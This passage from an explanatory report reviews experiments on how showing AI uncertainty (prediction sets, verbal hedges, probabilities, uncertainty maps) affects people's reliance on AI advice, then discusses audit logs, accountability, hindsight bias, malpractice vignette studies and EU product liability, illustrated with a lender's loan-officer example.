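The six effects are differences in average accuracy divided by the typical variation between participants, and all are statistically significant. The advantage can be modest in percentage points. On the emotion task, people with conformal sets were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people with three-label lists. Conformal sets didn't consistently make people faster.

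Conformal sets may have had the advantage because they were shorter on average, because their length showed how certain the model was, or both. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations, but conformal sets helped most when they contained a single label. When the researchers made the emotion sets longer without changing the model, accuracy fell to 56.9%, mainly because fewer sets had only one label.

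On two of the three tasks, the model alone was still more accurate than people with its help. On the emotion task, it was right 67.2% of the time, 8 percentage points more than people with conformal sets. On objects the model often got wrong, such as batteries and blankets, people with its help tended to do worse than people without it.

People chose a label from the conformal set about as often as its stated coverage suggested they should. On objects, for example, they did so 95% of the time, and coverage was 94%. This doesn't prove that they chose labels outside the set in the right cases. They also saw the correct answer after every response, so they could learn how far to trust the sets. Loan officers can't learn this as quickly, because they wait up to two years to find out whether a borrower has defaulted.

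Straitouri and colleagues proposed in 2023 that people be allowed to choose only from the set. Cresswell and colleagues note that the original paper tested this with simulated experts, and that a follow-up with real people compared only forced and free choice. The rule can affect only the cases where someone would otherwise choose a label outside the set. If a clerk would do so for 5 of 100 documents and be right about 3 of them, the rule turns those 3 correct labels into errors and can correct at most the other 2. It therefore suits staff who choose outside the set for bad reasons. A clerk who can see that a document is upside down or belongs to another applicant should be free to overrule the software.

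Hullman and colleagues argue that coverage alone doesn't necessarily help people decide. Since a prediction set doesn't rank its labels, two reasonable clerks can use the same set differently. A clerk who forgets that coverage is an average across cases may also trust large sets too much.

Uncertainty can also prompt people to look for more evidence. Hullman and colleagues describe an online doctor who sees that a rare but deadly skin condition is moderately likely and sends the patient to a specialist. The officer's survey has the same purpose. In most of the experiments described here, people had to choose an answer at once, so the results would not show this benefit.

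### Showing doubt in words

Language models can express doubt in words instead of numbers. According to Poelitz and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that hedges such as "I'm not sure" made people less confident in an AI's answers and less likely to accept them. This helps only if most of the answers people stop accepting are wrong.

Poelitz and colleagues tested this directly with a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI, GPT-4.1, picks it from 24 similar ones. The person can't see which piece the AI has picked. If there are two pink spirals and the person asks for "the pink spiral", the AI can easily pick the wrong one. The researchers showed 210 people recorded exchanges and asked whether they would accept each move. The AI had picked the right piece in 36% of these moves.

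| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | How confident the AI sounded, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% | 86 |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 86 |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 59 |
| The same, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 57 |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 83 |

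The original messages expressed no doubt, and people accepted right and wrong moves almost equally often. Leaving uncertainty out can therefore affect how much people rely on a prediction, because they can read plain wording as confidence.

Adding a precise description reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points without reducing acceptance of right ones, even though the AI sounded exactly as confident as before. People could compare the description with the instruction and notice a mismatch. The lender could similarly display "income $74,000, from the profit line of the 2025 tax return" and link to that page. Gor and colleagues also found that explanations citing specific clues in a question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often.

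The hedges on wrong moves helped further, but the researchers knew which moves were wrong when they placed the hedges. A real system has to rely on its own estimate, and here that estimate was little better than choosing moves at random. Of the 42 moves it marked as doubtful, 69% were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves. When a right move had a hedge, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%.

Compared with the description alone, hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty prevented about 4 wrong acceptances and about 7 right ones per 100 moves. These differences were not statistically significant, but they resemble the effect of a general warning. Participants only said what they would do, whereas a live partner might have asked for clarification and solved the problem.

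GPT-4.1's stated probabilities of having the right piece were well calibrated on average, but for the moves in the human study they were no better than chance at separating right from wrong. Across all 554 moves for which the researchers compared uncertainty measures, the average stated probability was 55%, and 53% of the pieces were right. In a related test with three models, adding similar pieces to the board raised the error rate from 19% to 50%, but the models' stated uncertainty hardly changed, and they often picked a lookalike almost as confidently as the right piece.

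### Trust and speed among doctors

Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, studied software that outlines infected areas on spinal scans and can add a coloured map showing where the outline is uncertain. Nine physicians each reviewed 30 cases, half with the map and half without.

| Average per case | Without the map | With the map |
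|---|---|---|
| Trust in the outline, 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Rated quality of the outline, 1 to 5 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Review time | 45.2 seconds | 38.6 seconds |

All three differences were statistically significant, and trust increased most among the least experienced physicians. None of the measures shows whether the physicians judged the outlines correctly. The researchers deliberately included good, medium and poor outlines but did not report trust separately for each level of quality, so it is unclear whether the map lowered trust in the poor ones, as it ideally would have. The map did not change the outlines, so the higher quality ratings suggest that it made similar outlines look better. Physicians may have saved time by looking straight at the doubtful areas, or by checking less.

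Areas that the map marked as more uncertain had more errors, and the map highlighted the region containing the error in four of five obvious failures. This is evidence about the software, but to learn whether the map helps physicians, Duan and colleagues would need to record which errors the physicians found and which correct outlines they changed.

Users' experience may affect their reliance on predictions more than the display of uncertainty does. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 21 clinicians judged real case notes for autism with and without an AI's suggestions, and saw no probabilities. When the AI was wrong, clinicians who had finished their medical training were right 67% of the time, but trainees were never right. When the AI was right, trainees were right 69% of the time and fully trained clinicians 56%. These percentages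 are very uncertain because at most ten decisions involved wrong advice. Clinicians' confidence was high whether the AI was right or wrong, so asking them how sure they felt would not have revealed when they were relying on wrong advice.

### When a display can improve accuracy

In the document example, suppose the software states 96% confidence for half of the 100 documents and 64% for the other half, and both figures are calibrated. Two clerks can see these figures.

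| Right labels | Where the software states 96% | Where it states 64% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 48 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 80 |
| Anna alone | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 70 |
| Ben alone | 46 of 50 | 28 of 50 | 74 |

If Anna accepts the confident labels and decides the rest herself, she and the software get 48 + 35 = 83 right, more than either gets alone. If Ben does the same, they get 48 + 28 = 76, fewer than the software alone. Ben is the more accurate clerk overall, but he and the software get the same documents wrong. Anna is better than the software on the documents it labels with low confidence, perhaps because she knows the local banks' stationery. Ben's result matches Poelitz and colleagues' explanation of the 2020 experiment.

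The displayed figures also have to be calibrated and vary between documents. If the software showed 96% for all 100 documents, Anna would have no reason to take over any of them, and the total would stay at 80. If it showed 64% for all of them, she might take over every document, and the total would be 70.

A single confident mistake can also affect later decisions. In one tournament, a question began by describing a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, and an AI teammate answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The answer was Christ. The team immediately muted the AI, which stopped it from answering that type of question for them for the rest of the game. According to Poelitz and colleagues, Rechkemmer and Yin found in 2022 that the accuracy people observe affects their acceptance of an AI's advice more than the AI's stated confidence does. Displaying a calibrated number may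 therefore have little effect on whether an officer who has just seen the model fail badly accepts its advice.

Finally, Poelitz and colleagues, citing Steyvers and colleagues (2025), note that even well-calibrated estimates must be communicated effectively. Asking users whether a display is clear is not a sufficient test of this. On the visual puzzles, people rated the probability display highest for clarity, understanding and trust, but it didn't significantly improve their accuracy.

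### Choosing what to show

The evidence is uneven, and it says least about the formats that matter most for a property valuation.

| Format | What the experiments found | Reasonable use at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | People accept confident predictions more often, without a demonstrated gain in accuracy | Comparing a default risk with the limit |
| Frequency, such as "14 of 100 similar borrowers" | None of these experiments tested it | Reminding readers that the figure describes a group |
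| Interval | None of these experiments tested it | Comparing the loan with the cap at the low end of the value |
| Prediction set | More accurate answers than with lists of fixed length | Choosing among many document types |
| Hedged words | Fewer wrong acceptances if the hedges mark real errors; otherwise people may reject good answers | Only after the lender has tested what triggers them |
| Uncertainty map | More trust and faster review; no measure of correct judgments | Pointing staff to doubtful parts of a scanned page |
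| Warning only in uncertain cases | Depends on which cases trigger it; a missing warning may reassure people | Starting a mandatory check |

The last format keeps the screen simple, but it may make people more likely to accept errors that carry no warning. In the puzzle study, people who saw hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty accepted 62% of the wrong moves that had no hedge, while people who saw no hedges accepted 56% of those moves. The researchers did not test this difference, and people who saw perfectly placed hedges accepted unhedged errors less often, so the effect may not be real. The lender can reduce the risk by showing the probability in every case and using the warning only to trigger an action.

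The evidence supports showing the loan officer the calibrated probability, the limit, and any check the policy requires, in a short display. The software should start the check itself. A message such as "The loan is 88% of the value at the low end of the interval, above the 85% cap, so a survey has been ordered" gives him the reason for the survey even if he doesn't notice that the interval is wide. For figures taken from documents, he should also see the source passage. A vague "moderate confidence" is of little use because he can't compare it with the limit.

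The lender should test any new display on its own staff, because most of the experiments used members of the public and AIs that were wrong far more often than a useful business system would be. The AI was wrong in 40% of the puzzles and LSAT questions, and in 64% of the moves in the piece-picking study. Someone who sees an error every second or third case will probably stay more alert than a clerk who sees one a day.

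For documents, the lender could randomly assign staff to the old or new display and count how many right and wrong labels each group accepts. It would need about 95 wrong labels per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the acceptance of wrong labels from 60% to 40%. If the software mislabels about 20% of documents, that means about 475 documents per display. The lender would need more if a few clerks made most of the decisions.

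The lender also has to check whether staff accept fewer correct labels. With two possible labels, a drop in that acceptance rate from 90% to 85% would cancel the whole gain, because correct labels are four times as common as wrong ones. Detecting a drop that small takes about 680 correct labels per display, or 850 documents. The lender could reach the first target sooner by planting extra errors among documents whose correct labels it already knows, but if it plants too many, staff will learn to distrust the software whichever display they see.

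## How a reviewable record affects decisions and blame

Unlike participants in most experiments on displayed uncertainty, the loan officer has to defend his decisions afterwards, because the lender stores what he saw, what he decided and why. Knowing this may change his decisions. The stored risk may also change how much an auditor or a court blames him if a loan goes bad. Researchers have studied both effects, but none of the experiments described here used an actual audit log.

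### When people expect to answer for a decision

People who rely on automation sometimes overlook problems that the system doesn't report, and sometimes follow instructions that contradict better information. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both kinds of mistake in a simulated flying task with 80 students. Half of them had an automated aid, which failed to report six of 100 events and gave wrong instructions about six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unreported events, compared with 0.2 for those without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, although they knew that their gauges were always accurate. Overall, the aid still raised correct responses from 84 to 89 out of 100.

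Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then tested accountability as a remedy in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students made fewer such errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* provides similar evidence from a smaller experiment, in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

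Professionals may react differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots in airline-style cockpits had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Checking also takes time. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins asked 40 people to manage resources with an AI agent. Those who expected to justify their strategy shared more and worked more slowly.

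Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, concluded from a large review that only specialised types of accountability make people more self-critical. People must know before forming an opinion that they will have to justify it to an audience whose preferred answer they don't know. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and the decision process rather than a particular result.

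In Beck's *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (2017), Tetlock says that people tend to move towards what their audience wants if they know what that is. When they can no longer change a decision, they put their effort into explaining why they were right and become more rigid. Hall (2015) cites studies that link accountability to more age stereotyping and to flawed performance evaluations.

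The lender's log meets some of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. The officer knows about it in advance, and he enters his own view before he sees the software's figures. But if he has heard that auditors care only about defaults, he can please them by refusing good applicants. He is also likely to defend his decision if he types his reason after waiving an accounts check, so the software should require a reason before it allows any waiver.

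### Does an override need more defending?

Suppose the software recommends refusing a loan that the officer would approve. He can agree with one click, but to disagree he has to write an explanation, which will be the first thing an auditor reads if the borrower defaults. The log might therefore lead him to follow the software even when he thinks it is wrong.

The main evidence for this prediction is indirect and comes from vignette studies, in which people read an invented case and judge it. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) recruited 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of 1,356. Each participant read about a doctor whose AI system recommended either the standard dose of a cancer drug or five times as much. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and in every version the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated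 from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The table gives the average ratings when the AI recommended the standard dose.

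| Who judged | Doctor accepted | Doctor rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 1.90 |
| American adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 0.71 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 0.51 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 0.72 |

When the AI recommended the usual dose, all four groups judged the doctor who rejected the advice more harshly than the one who accepted it. But rejecting it also meant departing from normal practice, which may explain much of the difference. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, rejecting it meant following normal practice, yet the 2020 participants still slightly favoured the doctor who accepted it, and the later groups rated the two decisions about equally. As Tobia and colleagues acknowledge, the harm also implied that any doctor who rejected the AI's advice had rejected correct advice. An officer making a decision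 doesn't know whether the advice is correct.

The smaller American difference in 2023 is not good evidence that attitudes have changed, because the two studies recruited people through different companies and the later one excluded nearly half of its American participants.

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports a behavioural experiment that found the opposite of the prediction. Workers gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then switch to it. They normally switched in about 30.5% of cases, but when an evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, they switched in only 26.2% and performed worse. Their caution was understandable, because other workers acting as evaluators penalised three additional uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

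Tetlock's account can explain both results. If the workers thought that copying a machine looked unskilled, they had a reason to copy it less. A loan officer whose manager asks about every override but never about agreement has a reason to override less. None of these experiments tested the effect of requiring a written reason for each override, so the lender would need to test it on its own staff. It could introduce the requirement in some branches first and compare how often officers reject recommendations that staff already know to be wrong. It could also ask for a reason in a random sample of agreements, so that agreeing isn't always the easier choice.

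### Readers who know how it ended

An auditor who opens the file after a default knows the outcome, which the officer did not. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable a known outcome was. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. People who didn't know the result gave a British victory an average probability of 34%. Others, who were told that the British had won, judged the probability from the same account and gave an average of 57%.

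Knowing the outcome can affect judgments of negligence. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski asked people about a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. Of those who judged beforehand, 24% thought the precaution was necessary, while 57% of those who learned that a flood had followed judged the city negligent for not taking it.

Outcome bias is the separate problem of judging a decision more harshly because it turned out badly, even when the reviewer knows what the decision maker knew. Baron and Hershey demonstrated it in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988) with cases such as a surgeon deciding to operate on a man with a heart condition. Participants knew that 8% of such patients die from the operation, but they rated the decision as better when the patient lived than when he died.

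They saw the 8% figure and still showed the bias. A stored default probability of 14% should therefore reduce hindsight bias more than outcome bias. With that figure on record, an auditor can't claim that the software had predicted a likely default, but she may still think worse of the officer because the borrower defaulted.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) makes a similar distinction for AI advice. Under outcome-graded reliance, accepting advice is appropriate only if the advice turns out to be right, while under strategy-graded reliance, it is appropriate if the AI could be expected to do better than the person. The paper calls the first definition problematic because the verdict depends on the outcome. The same objection applies to judging a loan officer by a single default.

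### Mock juries and radiologists

The closest experiment on blame after a missed warning is *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2025). More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Some read about a radiologist who was sued for missing a brain bleed in a stroke patient, and others about one who was sued for missing an abnormality in a patient's chest.

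The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One version had no AI. In two, the AI had also missed the abnormality, and in the other two it had found it. One version of each pair also gave the AI's error rate. In the pair where the AI had found the abnormality, this was the share of its findings that are false alarms. In the pair where it had missed the abnormality, this was the share of its all-clears that are wrong. The table shows the share of participants who sided against the radiologist when they didn't see an error rate.

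| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Chest abnormality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in the case | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it | 73% | 79% |

Radiologists who missed something that the AI had found were clearly worse off than those who had no AI. When the AI missed it too, radiologists gained little protection, since the small differences from the "no AI" version could easily be due to chance.

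Participants blamed the radiologist less when they saw the AI's error rates, according to Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026). This makes sense if the rates favoured him. A radiologist who dismisses an AI's finding looks less careless if half of its findings are false alarms, but disclosing the rate could make him look worse if only one in 50 is. So the result doesn't show that disclosing uncertainty always protects people.

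In a follow-up, the same team varied whether the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result, or twice, before and after seeing it. In both versions he missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient after a single read, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after a double read. The lender's fields for the officer's judgement before and after he sees the model's output could provide similar evidence of care.

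The participants judged written cases, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts, examine documents and discuss the verdict with each other. The participants also saw the AI's general error rate rather than its uncertainty about the patient in question, and they did not see a log. The results are therefore only suggestive for a mortgage default.

### Judging the officer after a default

Suppose the self-employed applicant stops paying after eighteen months. The reviewer should first judge the approval without knowing the outcome, rather than knowing it and trying to ignore it. The software can mix her file with those of borrowers who had similar risks and repaid, and store the reviewer's assessment before revealing who repaid.

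The reviewer then has four questions to answer from the original entry:

- Was the loan within the limits in force? The default probability was 14% and the limit about 17%.
- Did the officer respond to the warnings? He ordered the survey, and its result kept the loan below the cap.
- Was he right to waive the accounts check? He had three years of tax returns. The reviewer should read them and ask whether they answered the question that the check would have answered.
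- What did he not know? The screen never showed him that one of the five networks had estimated a 35% risk.

If the returns did show a steady profit, the approval was reasonable and the default was one of the 14 in 100 that the lender had accepted. If they showed that most of the profit came from a single client who was about to leave, the waiver was a mistake, and would have been one even if she had repaid. Auditors who examine only defaults will miss such mistakes in loans that were repaid.

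One file is weak evidence of the officer's general judgement, so the next step is to look at all his decisions. Suppose he approved 300 loans with an average stated risk of 12%. If the risks were accurate and the defaults independent, about 36 loans should default, with a standard deviation of about 6. A total of 39 would be unremarkable, however bad any one file looked, but 55 would need an explanation. The model may have understated the risks. If colleagues' loans with the same stated risks also defaulted too often, the lender should recalibrate the model before criticising the officer.

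The lender can learn more about him from the decisions in which he departed from the rules. Suppose he waived 80 accounts checks, on loans with an average stated risk of 14%. About 11 should default, give or take 3. If 20 did, and the loans on which his colleagues waived checks defaulted about as often as predicted, he is probably waiving checks that he needs. The lender can retrain him or withdraw his permission to waive them without deciding whether this one borrower's default was his fault.

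This focus on procedure also has drawbacks. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments focused on its benefits but also discusses its blind spots. An officer may learn to write acceptable reasons without making better decisions. The totals help reveal this, because well-written reasons don't reduce defaults.

### What EU liability law rewards

Companies also decide what to record with future lawsuits in mind. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

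It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, with some exceptions for professional use. Purely financial loss and discrimination are not grounds for a claim on their own, so a borrower who can't repay or an applicant who was refused a loan would normally have to claim under other law, such as contract, consumer or anti-discrimination law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025.

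A better example is software that sets insulin doses. Suppose a patient goes to hospital after an overdose and sues the manufacturer. Under Article 9, if the patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The court must protect trade secrets and limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form.

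Under Article 10, the court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence. It also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use or did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered. The directive's introduction gives the example of products that lack legally required logging functions. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the court can presume either one, provided the patient shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

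Manufacturers therefore have mixed incentives to record uncertainty. A manufacturer that stores a 30% probability of a dangerous dose may have to disclose it. If the software gave the dose without a warning, that figure would be powerful evidence against the manufacturer. A manufacturer can avoid creating this evidence by not storing the probability, and the AI Act's logging duty doesn't explicitly require it to be stored.

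But leaving the figure out is risky for the manufacturer. Without it, the patient may find it harder to prove a defect, which strengthens the case for presuming one. The manufacturer would then have to rebut that presumption without evidence of what the software estimated or whether its safeguards worked. A company has good reason to keep its estimates if they are well calibrated and its software acts on them. Companies that have computed the risk but have no procedure for responding to it are the most tempted to omit them. Deleting a stored figure after an accident is worse than keeping it or never recording it, and may itself break the law.

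### Does a stated risk protect the person or expose him?

tianpan.co's *The Accountability Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that disclosing low confidence shifts accountability to whoever approves the recommendation, because that person knew it might be wrong. A provider could exploit this by attaching "low confidence" to every output and leaving users to take the blame. The opposing argument is that a stored risk protects the officer, because it proves that he took a risk that his employer had authorised.

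Whether the record protects a loan officer or exposes him to blame depends on the rest of the entry. "Default risk 14%, limit 17%, approved" protects him, because the lender chose the limit and responsibility for accepting such risks lies mainly with the people who set it. "Default risk 22%, limit 17%, approved, no reason given" rightly exposes him, because he exceeded the limit without recording a reason. An entry with only "confidence: low" is the most dangerous for him. It shows that he had a warning but not what he should have done, so after a default a reader can easily decide that he should have refused.

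The experiments offer each side some support. Bernstein and colleagues found that jurors blamed a radiologist more for missing what the AI had found, and less when they knew the AI's error rates. MIT IDE's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) reports that AI input reduced users' perceived responsibility for racial bias. These findings concern the AI's involvement or its general reliability. A direct test of either claim would need to compare the same decision with and without a stored probability for the individual case, and none of these studies did so.

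Such a test would be simple to run with mock jurors, who could each read one of three versions of the self-employed borrower's default: one without a stated risk, one with "14%" alone, or one with "14%, limit 17%". If jurors blamed the officer less after reading the third version than the second, that would support storing the limit beside the probability for the officer's sake as well as the auditor's.

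*Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions already keep permanent records of AI findings with patients' images. In a European survey that it cites, 41% of radiologists expected to bear the legal responsibility for an AI system's bad outcome, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. If staff believe that every recorded doubt will count against them, they may avoid recording their own. The lender should tell them in advance how reviewers will use the entries, and then clear officers of blame when their reasonable decisions turn out badly.
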